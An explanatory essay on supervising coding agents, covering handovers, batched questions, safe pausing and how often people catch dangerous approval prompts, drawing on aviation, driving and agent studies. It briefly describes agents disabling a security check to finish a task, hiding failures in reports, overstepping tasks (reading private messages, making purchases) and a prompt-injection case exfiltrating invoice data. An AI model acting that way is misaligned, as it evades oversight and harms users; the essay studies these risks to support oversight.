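In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. As automation took on more of the work, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness declined and people performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. Wickens and others had reported a more favourable result in 2010, when a higher degree of automation did not necessarily worsen the response to failures.

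Coding agents are well past that boundary, since they select actions and carry them out. They could still be worth using if failures are rare. Suppose an agent saves a developer ten minutes on each task that goes well, while each failure takes her an extra hour because she has lost track of the work. She saves time overall as long as fewer than one task in seven fails. This calculation doesn't account for failures that do much more damage, such as deleting the customer database.

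The agent's requests also differ from the failures in these experiments. A participant whose expert system stopped working had lost its help, but a developer at an approval prompt can still ask the agent to explain its request, or refuse and let it try another way. She may need to understand only enough to make one decision. The meta-analysis applies better when the agent has stopped or gone wrong and she has to finish the work herself.

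### When the agent can wait

Most coding agents can pause, so a developer taking over doesn't face the emergency that a driver can. She still has to reconstruct what happened, which can be harder for her than for a driver. A driver can see most of what she needs through the windscreen and in the mirrors, and doesn't have to know why the car changed lanes five minutes ago. A developer often needs the history because she can see what changed in the code but not always why. For example, an agent may have disabled a security check because it found that the check was broken, or because the check kept it from finishing the task. The edited file looks the same in both cases, but the developer should keep the change in the first case and reverse it in the second.

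Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make this reconstruction difficult. The relevant information is spread across the agent's reasoning, plans and tool calls, and a supervisor may be unable to find out even why the agent changed course. She cannot rely on the agent's explanation either, because the reasoning it gives may not be what led to the action, and its reports can hide failures. The position paper reports no measurements of its own, so it identifies what takes the supervisor's time but not how much time it takes.

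Measurements of interrupted programming give some idea of how much time a handover takes. Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber, in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2011), analysed 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers. Programmers started editing again within a minute of coming back only about one time in ten. In nearly all sessions, they looked at other parts of the code before they changed anything. The recordings show when a programmer resumed editing, which is comparable to a driver's first touch on the steering wheel, but not when she had fully recovered her train of thought.

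Those programmers were mostly going back to work they had been doing themselves. A developer who takes over from an agent may have no memory of the code to draw on, which suggests she would need longer. But to approve an action, she may only need to understand one command rather than a whole program.

Recent research on developers and agents has mostly recorded effort in other ways. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, most developers reported a lighter workload with agents, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. Wu and colleagues also describe work by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as proof the code was correct. Mitchell and colleagues quote the same research's description of developers who had become "cognitively distant from the code they must review".

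Wu and colleagues cite two studies that measured time, both with older tools. In one, programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying suggestions from Copilot, an assistant that completes code as they type. In the other, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. Current agents are far more capable, so the 19% is weak evidence of how they affect working time. The developers' mistaken belief is still a reason not to estimate the time a handover takes by asking people how long it took.

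The rule for asking requires an estimate of how many minutes of a supervisor's time one handover takes, from notification to recovery, and neither these findings nor the program's logs provide one. The logs record when a prompt appeared and when the supervisor answered. That interval may include her lunch break, and it leaves out the time she needs to get back into her email afterward. Takeover times from driving studies also leave out this recovery time, because they stop at the driver's first steering or braking. A supervisor who approves a request has to hand the work back and resume her own, so one prompt makes her switch tasks twice.

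### Asking several questions at once

An agent can reduce the number of handovers by saving up its questions. In an invented example, each handover takes a developer three minutes of switching and catching up, plus one minute to decide each question. If the agent interrupts her 12 times in a day with one question each time, she spends 48 minutes on handovers. If it collects the same questions into three reviews of four, she spends 21.

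| | 12 separate questions | 3 reviews of 4 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Switching and catching up | 12 × 3 = 36 minutes | 3 × 3 = 9 minutes |
| Deciding | 12 × 1 = 12 minutes | 12 × 1 = 12 minutes |
| Total | 48 minutes | 21 minutes |

All the time saved comes from avoiding nine handovers. Batching saves time overall unless the delay adds more than 27 minutes of expected rework, which can arise when the agent builds on a wrong assumption that an earlier answer would have corrected.

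In each review, three of the four questions have had to wait, so the agent postpones nine questions a day. Each postponement saves the developer three minutes and is worthwhile if it adds less than three minutes of expected rework. If a mistake discovered late takes 30 minutes to repair, the chance of a mistake per postponed question must be below 10%. At 5%, the expected rework is 9 × 0.05 × 30, or 13.5 minutes a day, which is less than the 27 minutes saved. At 20%, it is 54 minutes, and the developer would have been better off with the interruptions.

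Most sets of questions include some that are more urgent than others. A question about a file's name can wait all day, but one about the task's goal usually can't. On one set of tasks in Gulati and colleagues' experiments, the success rate fell by 28 percentage points when the agent learned a missing goal 30% of the way through instead of 10%. If a failed task takes the developer 100 minutes to put right, that delay adds 28 minutes of expected rework, more than nine times what she saves by postponing the question. The agent should ask about the goal immediately and save the question about file names for later.

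Grouping questions reduces the time she spends catching up only if the questions are about the same work. Four questions about the same change to the login code need roughly one three-minute catch-up between them. If the questions come from four agents working on unrelated projects, she may have to catch up four times in one sitting, and the review takes nearly 16 minutes instead of seven. Grouping then saves her only the repeated switches away from her own work and back. Grouping questions by project would save her more time than grouping them by the hour they arrived.

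A long batch could also lead her to skim the later questions. If she decides the last two without reading them, the log shows a five-minute review instead of a seven-minute one, which makes batching look better than it is.

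## Carrying out the handover and handling silence

A handover takes longer when the person has to reconstruct what the agent could have told her. If an agent stops halfway through a change and asks only "Continue?", the developer has to find out what it was doing, whether anything is broken at the moment and what a "yes" would set in motion. The agent can do most of that work before it asks. A full handover has six steps:

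1. Reach a point where the agent can safely pause.
2. Explain why it is handing over.
3. Show the present state, including anything that nobody can undo.
4. Name the decision, the deadline and what will happen if no answer comes.
5. Confirm who now controls what.
6. When the person hands control back, find out what she changed before going on.

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a US Army review, similarly recommends that aircraft automation signal clearly when and why control passes, and give ample warning before it withdraws. This advice comes from older theories and design principles, so it is a better guide to what a handover should contain than to how much time each part saves. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, found that adaptive systems worked better when they followed the etiquette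 of a human crew, but it found few detailed guidelines for designing such systems.

### Early warnings and useful information

The driving experiments give some support for warning people early. Drivers in Merat's study steered more steadily when the automation had switched off on schedule, though perhaps partly because the other switch-offs came when they were looking away. But a very early request can look like a false alarm.

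A two-stage warning avoids some of this. An agent that expects to need a decision in 20 minutes can say so now, then send the question when it reaches a safe place to pause. The developer can finish her email first. But if the agent turns out not to need her, she has prepared for nothing, and after a few false alarms she will probably stop preparing.

Endsley and Kiris's experiment suggests that more facts will not help the developer much, because people who had relied on full automation lacked understanding rather than facts. She recovers faster if the agent tells her why it changed the three files that matter and what depends on them than if it lists all 40 changed files. Programmers usually look around the code before they resume editing, so links to the relevant places should save her some searching.

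### Misreading who has control

Mode confusion occurs when people misread what the automation is doing or who has control. It leads to mode errors, in which a person does something that would have been right in a different mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, attributes such errors to both the person, who has lost track of the mode, and the machine, which responds differently to the same input depending on the mode.

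The oil tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off the south-west coast of England in 1967. According to *Mode error* (2016), a short reference entry, the crew assumed the steering was in manual mode, but it was in a mode that disconnected the wheel, so turning it did nothing. The ship was already dangerously close to the rocks, so the wrong mode was not the whole cause, but it lost the crew time when they had little to spare.

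The best-known research on the problem comes from airliners with "glass cockpits", in which screens replace most of the dials. Nadine Sarter and David Woods collected pilots' experiences with the flight management system, the computer that helps plan and fly the route, and tested in an experiment how well pilots understood it. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode* (Sarter and Woods, 1995) explains that having more modes makes such systems more flexible but also gives the pilot more work. The pilot has to know more about how the system works, choose the right mode for the situation and keep track of which one is active. Designers who add modes without supporting this extra work create new ways to fail. An autopilot can also change mode without the pilot touching anything, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude.

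*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, reports four then-recent airline accidents involving mode problems. It traces such problems to mistaking which mode is active, not understanding what that mode does, and failing to predict what will come next. These problems have persisted. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) recounts that the US airlines' trade association called on carriers to prevent common mode errors, and the aviation-safety researcher Barshi cites work from 1989 to 2024 on "automation surprises", in which automation behaves in ways its supervisor did not expect.

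In Claude Code, too, the same input can have different effects. Shift+Tab can either leave plan mode or approve the plan. Anthropic explains that one option in the plan approval menu normally approves the plan and starts auto mode, but instead switches the session to bypass mode if the user launched it with bypass mode enabled. This change appears in capital letters in the option's label, which helps users who read it but not those who choose by position out of habit.

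To avoid confusion about who is flying, one pilot says "you have control" and the other answers "I have control". A coding agent needs to be similarly explicit about who controls each thing it can change, because a handover may cover only part of the work. If the agent has paused but a script it started is still writing to the database, a status of "paused" is misleading. If the status were "Agent paused; import script still running", the developer would know that the data may change while she is looking at it.

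### How an automated car hands over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out a complete handover procedure for cars with automated lane keeping. These cars steer, brake and accelerate by themselves at up to 130 kilometres an hour, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The driver activates the system and can override it at any time.

The car issues a transition demand to ask the driver to take over. For an event it knows about beforehand, such as its motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough that it could still stop before the event if the driver never responded. For roadworks, bad weather or a fault, it must do so as soon as it detects the problem. The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond.

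| Time since the demand | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Shows a picture of hands and a steering wheel, adds a sound or a vibration, and suspends films and other distractions on its built-in displays |
| By 4 seconds | Makes the warning stronger, including one the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which it turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop |
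| After stopping | Switches the system off and stays where it is until the driver acts |

These rules determine how early a planned demand has to come. At 130 kilometres an hour, the car covers about 361 metres in the ten seconds. Under the regulation, it should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, and stopping at that rate takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. If the car keeps its speed until it starts to brake, it has to make the demand at least 524 metres, or about 19 seconds, before its exit.

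Ten seconds is too short for some drivers, since the slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried handovers took more than 25 seconds. The regulation also requires enough time for a safe transition, so a manufacturer may have to allow more. If the driver isn't ready in time, she can still take over during the manoeuvre, and if she is asleep, the car stops on its own.

Stopping also carries risks, so the car should stop where the risk is lowest, such as on the hard shoulder. If it cannot change lanes, it stops in its lane with traffic behind it. After a severe fault, it may start the manoeuvre at once, because driving for ten more seconds could be worse.

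Several provisions guard against mode confusion. If the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a demand, the car may hand over only after it confirms that she is attentive, for example by checking that she is looking at the road. When the system switches off, it must indicate that it is off. It also may not leave another function continuously steering or controlling the speed, because a driver could then believe that the car was still steering when only its cruise control was on. Some corrective steering may fade out gradually.

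The car also checks beforehand that the driver is available to respond, by looking for at least two signs, such as blinking or head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it warns her and makes a transition demand within 15 seconds.

These times appear to be current. The text took effect in January 2023, and the summaries of four later supplements on GlobalAutoRegs' tracking page, *UN R157*, mention no change to the times. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted a broader regulation on automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as No. 185. A further supplement to No. 157, put forward for a vote that month, would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation. When the forum adopted No. 185, the motoring federation FIA warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against underestimating the demands on people who must supervise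 such systems.

### Stopping an agent safely

For an agent, the equivalent of pulling over is to finish the current atomic step, save a checkpoint, release what it is holding and stop. An atomic step is one that the system completes entirely or not at all. A checkpoint records how far the work has got, so that the agent or the developer can resume from there. The agent may be holding a lock on a table, and if it pauses overnight without releasing the lock, nobody else can update the table until morning. It may also have a temporary password that stays valid while it waits.

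Some work has no safe stopping point unless the agent creates one, and stopping partway can be worse than finishing or never starting. In an invented example, a shop stores its customers' balances in dollars and wants them in cents. An agent starts multiplying the balances of 100,000 accounts by 100, but stops to ask a question after 60,000. The website still treats every balance as dollars, so a customer with $25 in a converted account now appears to have $2,500. Switching the website to cents would correct the first 60,000 accounts, but a customer with $25 in one of the other 40,000 would appear to have 25 cents. Starting again from the beginning would multiply the first 60,000 balances by 100 a second time.

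The agent could run the whole conversion as one transaction, a group of changes that the database either applies or cancels together. But on a large table, this might block purchases for as long as it runs. A safer design leaves the old balances alone and writes the balances in cents to a new column, 1,000 accounts at a time. Each batch is its own transaction, which also records the last account converted. The agent can then stop after any batch, for a minute or a week, while the website keeps using the old column. If customers buy things in the meantime, the agent must copy their balances again before the website switches to the new column. The switch is the only step the agent must finish or reverse before it pauses.

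Under the car regulation, a car should not begin an ordinary lane change if it knows that a transition demand will come during the change. An agent should likewise not begin the switch if it already has a question about the new balances, or if its password expires in two minutes. It should settle either problem first, while waiting is still harmless.

An agent should not finish its current step if that step is doing the damage. A developer who sees the agent overwriting good data doesn't want it to process another 1,000 accounts before it stops. She needs one control that pauses the agent at the next safe point and another that stops it immediately, much as the car may skip the ten seconds when it has a severe fault. The immediate stop also has to end any scripts and subagents that the agent started, or they will keep running.

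### When there is nobody to ask

An unattended agent cannot wait for a person to respond. Developers can start Claude Code from a script, such as one that runs nightly. According to Anthropic, in recent versions such a run starts in Manual mode unless someone has set another mode, and Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it. The lack of a human response therefore has the same effect as a refusal.

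But a refusal can stop the work at a bad point. In the balance conversion, the developer's rules might allow the agent to update the website's settings but not to restart the website, which is needed for the new settings to take effect. The agent changes the settings, the program refuses the restart, and the night's work ends with the website still running on its old settings. The new ones will take effect whenever someone next restarts it. To prevent this, the agent should check before it starts that it has permission for every step, including those needed to undo the change. Before Anthropic changed the default, some unattended runs could start in auto mode, so an upgrade can cause the same problem in a job that used to work.

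Auto mode carries the opposite risk because it encourages the agent to keep working without asking for clarification. The agent still asks when the user's instructions explicitly rely on it to, so a developer who wants to approve the switch to the new column should say so in her instructions. If she will be away, she should also give the agent a safe place to stop, such as after the conversion but before the switch.

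Browser agents often hand over at a login or a payment. In ChatGPT's built-in browser, the user can sign in while the agent waits, and Claude in Chrome leaves all purchases to the user. The page before the payment button is a natural place to pause because nobody has spent anything yet. If the pause is long, a shop may log the user out or release the seats she reserved, so the agent should keep its own note of what it was buying and at what price. After a payment attempt, the agent has to check whether the payment went through before it tries anything again, because she could be charged twice if it sees an error page and asks her to pay once more.

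### Two messages about the same event

Suppose the agent in the balance example, now using the safer design, finds a problem after 60,000 accounts. A poor handover message might be:

> I've run into an issue with some of the balances. The migration is partly complete. Would you like me to continue?

A better one would be:

> I paused at 15:40 with 60,000 of 100,000 accounts done, and I need a decision from you by 17:00. Fourteen of the remaining balances include fractions of a cent, such as $10.005, and the new column takes only whole cents. Should I round them to the nearest cent, which changes the total by at most 7 cents, or leave them for you to correct? The website still uses the old balances, which I have not changed. None of my scripts are running and I hold no locks. The email telling the finance team to expect the change tonight has gone out, and I can't recall it. The remaining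 accounts take about an hour, and the switch is due at 18:00. If you haven't answered by 17:00, the switch won't happen tonight. I won't change the database until you tell me to resume.

The first message takes a few seconds to read, but a "yes" to it could mean that the agent should round the balances, skip them or start again. "Partly complete" might also alarm the developer into restoring yesterday's backup, which would wipe out today's purchases. The second message takes under a minute to read and she can answer it in one word, though a message that long would be a nuisance for a question about a file name. Both messages are invented and nobody has compared them in a test, so the difference in time is a guess.

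A clear message can also be wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that an agent's reports can hide failures, and a developer is more likely to trust a message that looks complete. The surrounding program should therefore fill in whatever it can check itself, such as the number of accounts converted, the locks held and the scripts still running. The agent has to supply the reason for stopping and the choices, because the program has no record of them.

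### Taking the work back

When the developer returns control, the agent's picture of the work may be out of date. Claude Code avoids this for plans by letting her edit the proposed plan in a text editor before the agent proceeds, so the agent follows her corrected version. Changes she makes directly to files or data are easier to miss, and an agent working from what it read an hour ago could overwrite them.

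In the balance example, she might correct the 14 odd balances herself and also fix a mistake in account 812. The agent converted account 812 before the pause, so its new balance in cents is now wrong. If the agent resumes at account 60,001, it will miss her correction. It should first compare the old column with its checkpoint and list the changes, which are the 14 balances it asked about and account 812. Then it can tell her that it will convert account 812 again and continue with the rest, so she can object before it starts.

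## Making approval requests that people review

An approval prompt limits an agent only if the person might refuse. If a developer clicks "allow" on every prompt without reading it, she nominally makes each decision, but the agent does everything it would have done in bypass mode, only more slowly. Evidence from 2026 suggests that people give many approvals with almost no review, although estimates of how often they catch a bad request vary widely.

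### What an approval rate can show

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues connect the company's earlier figure of 93% with approval fatigue, where users pay less attention as prompts accumulate.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive. If one prompt in 1,000 proposes something harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts, which is almost the same as the 100% approved by someone who never reads them. Refusals are also hard to interpret, because a user may refuse a harmless command just to redirect the agent.

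Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. Anthropic sees this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which is probably right, since it is hard to object to a plan without reading some of it. But a plan also contains more to object to. A plan for rewriting login code may contain a dozen choices, and the developer can reject it because she dislikes one of them, whereas a command to run the tests is usually fine.

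### One dangerous command per session

For a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing harmful.

The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

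Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to justify a new default. It did not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused in this study, and a reviewer who refuses everything would score 100%. The testers also had no code or customers at risk. Someone working in a stranger's test project may reasonably assume that nothing in it matters, so developers on real projects probably catch more. The testers may have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated, but that seems unlikely to make up for having nothing at stake.

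Planting only one dangerous command per session made such commands rare, as they are in ordinary work. But it also gave only one yes-or-no result per tester, so we can't tell from the results whether one person in seven reads every prompt or everyone reads about one prompt in seven. Finding the careful reviewers would help a company only in the first case, because in the second everyone leaves most prompts unread.

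The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but people who get through 50 prompts in a session may have clicked quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the command. Older research on security warnings makes fatigue the more likely explanation. Salerno and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Vance and others, which used brain imaging, eye tracking and field experiments, as evidence that people pay less attention to a warning they have seen repeatedly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. It also cites a field study of browser warnings in which people's responses depended strongly on the warning's design, so better prompts might help.

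### Harm in flagged sessions

Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, where severe unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, but the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data.

Differences in how sessions are flagged could produce this gap by themselves. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain severe unrequested harm, and the safety systems flag all 63. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because longer runs contain more that looks suspicious, then the share of flagged sessions with severe harm is 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the modes are equally dangerous.

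Some of the harm in manual sessions may also have come from commands that nobody was asked to approve, because broad allow-rules still apply in Manual mode. That harm would be poor evidence of how well people review requests.

### Catch rates in independent experiments

Two independent experiments found much higher catch rates. One was the experiment on permission rules mentioned earlier, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. This figure may understate their care, because one of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm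 the flight, which 30 of 34 people allowed and some would have welcomed. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68%.

Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt, which briefly described the action, refused 45% of the unsafe requests.

| Study | Bad requests per person | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% |
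| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The studies differed in their people, tasks and harms, so we can't isolate one cause from the table. But someone who sees a bad request every two or three prompts soon learns to look for them. The sessions were also short, and Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of shell commands. A working developer may see hundreds of harmless prompts before a dangerous one, so 13.6% is probably the better estimate for her, even though the study behind it has weaknesses.

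Even careful reviewers can miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents at work. They ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

### How developers describe their reviewing

Developers who review code carefully don't seem to bring the same care to approval prompts. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of careful code reviewers often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. The type of action mattered more. Only 21% often skipped close review when approving requests to read secrets or other sensitive files, compared with 36% for access to the internet and outside services.

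Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and see more prompts. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

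In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim them. A third said they had become less careful over time. Self-reports like these probably make people sound more careful than they are.

Skimming approval requests can be sensible because it lets people save their attention for the risky ones. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 76.6% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so many people evidently sort requests at a glance. Skimming fails when a dangerous command looks routine. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like an ordinary installation step but runs whatever code the script contains.

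### Correcting the rule for asking

The earlier rule, to ask when the expected loss p × L is greater than the burden of asking, k, assumed a perfect reviewer. A real reviewer catches only a share c of harmful actions. If the agent asks her, the expected loss is k + (1 − c) × p × L, because the harm she misses still happens. If the agent doesn't ask, it is p × L. Asking is therefore better when

p × c × L > k

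With p at 0.001 and k at 0.25 minutes, as before, the loss has to exceed 250/c minutes.

| Reviewer | Catch rate c | Ask if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 250 minutes |
| The classifier in the tester study | 0.89 | 281 minutes |
| Testers early in a session | 0.17 | 1,471 minutes |
| Testers on average | 0.136 | 1,838 minutes |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | 5,000 minutes |

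The classifier's row uses the same k only for comparison, because the classifier's reviews take none of the developer's time. For the average tester, the threshold rises from about half a working day to nearly four days. If each prompt instead takes the four minutes assumed earlier for a full handover, the threshold rises to about 29,400 minutes, or 12 working weeks.

Asking an inattentive supervisor is therefore a poor safeguard, and the designer needs another one rather than letting the agent go ahead with anything below the threshold. For the earlier deletion that would lose 10,000 minutes of work, asking a reviewer who catches 13.6% lowers the average loss only from 10 minutes to 8.9, including her time, whereas taking a snapshot first lowered it to 0.12.

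The corrected rule still treats c as fixed, but prompts may lower it. Suppose 50 routine prompts lower a reviewer's catch rate from 17% to 5%, and ten deletions like this one follow. Across the ten, she would have prevented an average of 17 minutes of loss at the higher rate, but prevents only 5 at the lower one. The routine prompts therefore add 12 minutes of loss to the 12.5 minutes she spent answering them, so their true k is nearly double. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires in this way, and in simulations oversight worked best at an intermediate load. Nobody has yet fitted that model to real reviewers.

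### Sending fewer prompts

Yan's experiment gives little support for removing prompts as a remedy for fatigue. In one condition, a model allowed eight harmless actions without asking and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. These participants answered ten prompts instead of 18, but blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the 59.6% blocked by participants who were asked about every action. However, 18 prompts in about 11 minutes are unlikely to exhaust anyone, so the experiment hardly tested whether removing prompts helps people who would otherwise answer a hundred.

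A stronger reason to remove prompts is that people otherwise switch them off, which reduces their catch rate to zero. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 accidents and weaknesses that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without approval, often to avoid a large number of requests. The safest prompts to remove are those for actions with a low p × L, such as test runs, because removing them loses little even if the reviewer pays no more attention to the remaining prompts.

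### Showing effects instead of commands

A request can look harmless because the prompt shows only the next step. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename is ordinary, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

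Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt, with 20 people each.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| These details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

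Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the effect may have helped further. After statistical adjustment, it improved on the log by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either version. Participants found the two fuller prompts considerably more demanding than the short one.

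The fuller, effect-based prompt is therefore worth using only for actions that could do a lot of damage. With it, people took 16.9 seconds longer than with the short description and caught 30.8 percentage points more of the unsafe requests. If p is 0.001, the extra protection outweighs the extra reading when the possible loss is above about 914 minutes. People also refused 5.8 percentage points more of the safe requests, and if each wrong refusal wastes five minutes, the threshold rises to about 1,860 minutes. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, so these catch rates are probably too high for everyday work.

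For the branch deletion in the opening example, a prompt could read: "Deletes 14 branches from the shared server. Three contain work that exists nowhere else, and other people wrote two of those three." The developer would see at once that the agent had misunderstood her. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also show whether and how the user can undo an action.

The program must get these facts from its own records, because the agent's account may contain the same mistake as its command. It can still miss some. Hossain and colleagues' monitoring program detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test, and for the rest a reviewer would have seen a statement without the crucial fact. For file changes, a staging filesystem such as YoloFS avoids some of this guesswork, because the user reviews what the command actually changed.

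### Reviewing plans and batches

Reviewing a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes two systems that use plan review. ACE, a research system, asks for a single decision on an abstract plan. Devin, a coding agent, asks once about the plan and again about the finished changes. Devin's users can comment on a plan, so they don't have to choose between accepting a flawed plan and rejecting a mostly good one.

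Plan review suits the problems that developers report most. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A developer can often spot a misunderstanding in a plan but is less likely to find a risky command there, since the agent may not propose it until something goes wrong an hour later. In the invoice example, the plan would have been fine, because the agent read the hidden instructions only after it started work.

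A further check partway through can catch such changes of direction. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, compared checks during a task with the more usual practice of inspecting the result after the agent finishes. According to Salerno and colleagues, the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks. Without such checks, an early error can spread through the later steps and force the agent to start again.

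Batching also replaces many prompts with one review, but there is little evidence that people review batches well. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agent's code. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines that changed, were less likely to carelessly approve four types of action, including destructive commands, though they may simply be more careful people. A batch of file changes should probably be small enough to read as a diff, and the user should be able to reject one change without losing the rest.

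### Adding a second reviewer

Anthropic's figures from the tester study show how a person and a classifier would perform together. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The number of commands that both allowed and the number that both blocked can be calculated from the totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
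|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If either the classifier or a tester could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, presumably because the missed ones were subtler. Human review adds most when the reviewer notices problems that the classifier misses, and these testers seldom did.

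Far fewer commands would have been stopped if the testers had made the same choices but could overrule the classifier. Only the 137 commands that both refused, or 13%, would have been blocked. Similarly, the model in Yan's experiment sent every case of overreach to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Yan's prompts described each action neutrally, and people might have refused more if they had known that a model had objected and why. But for the most harmful actions, a second reviewer should be able to block the action with no option to overrule it, as auto mode's hard rules do.

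A second human reviewer would be of limited help. If two people each catch 13.6% and their lapses are independent, together they catch about 25%. Each may also check less carefully because they expect the other to look.

A reviewing model can also protect against hidden instructions like those in the invoice example. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, ran 72 such attacks ten times each against several models. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% succeeded when a model reviewed its requests. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the classifier had almost nothing to prevent, because only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode. OpenAI has since updated its reviewing model.

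### Where a person should still decide

Anthropic recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though the company's testers caught so little. This is reasonable because a large enough possible loss justifies even a weak reviewer's time. The reviewer may also know things that the classifier has no access to, for example that a customer is relying on the old database until Friday. And if such requests are rare, she is less likely to grow used to them.

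Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that auto mode's main risks were far lower than with "the average human reviewer". An engineer who reviews only five production commands a week, with time to check each one, might do better than that average, but nobody has measured how many dangerous commands people catch under those conditions. High stakes do not necessarily make people careful, since developers doing safety-critical work reported careless approvals to Wu and colleagues.

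Switching from auto mode to Manual for production work also replaces the classifier with the user. On the tester study's commands, she would have to catch more than 89% of the dangerous ones to do better than the classifier. Keeping the classifier and adding her review would be safer, with either able to stop the action. Claude Code's permission rules apply before the classifier in auto mode, so she could write a rule that makes the agent ask before any command that touches production. She would then see a few prompts about serious actions, without the routine ones that get her into the habit of clicking "allow".

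## Keeping the supervisor able to take over

An engineer who sees only a few serious requests a week may read each one carefully and still miss what is wrong, because the agent now does the work that would have taught her to notice it. A program can lower the agent's autonomy and give her some work that the agent could have done safely, so that she supervises better afterwards.

The supervisor needs to stay alert from hour to hour and maintain her skill from month to month. The best experiments on returning work to people are about alertness.

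### Ten minutes of manual work

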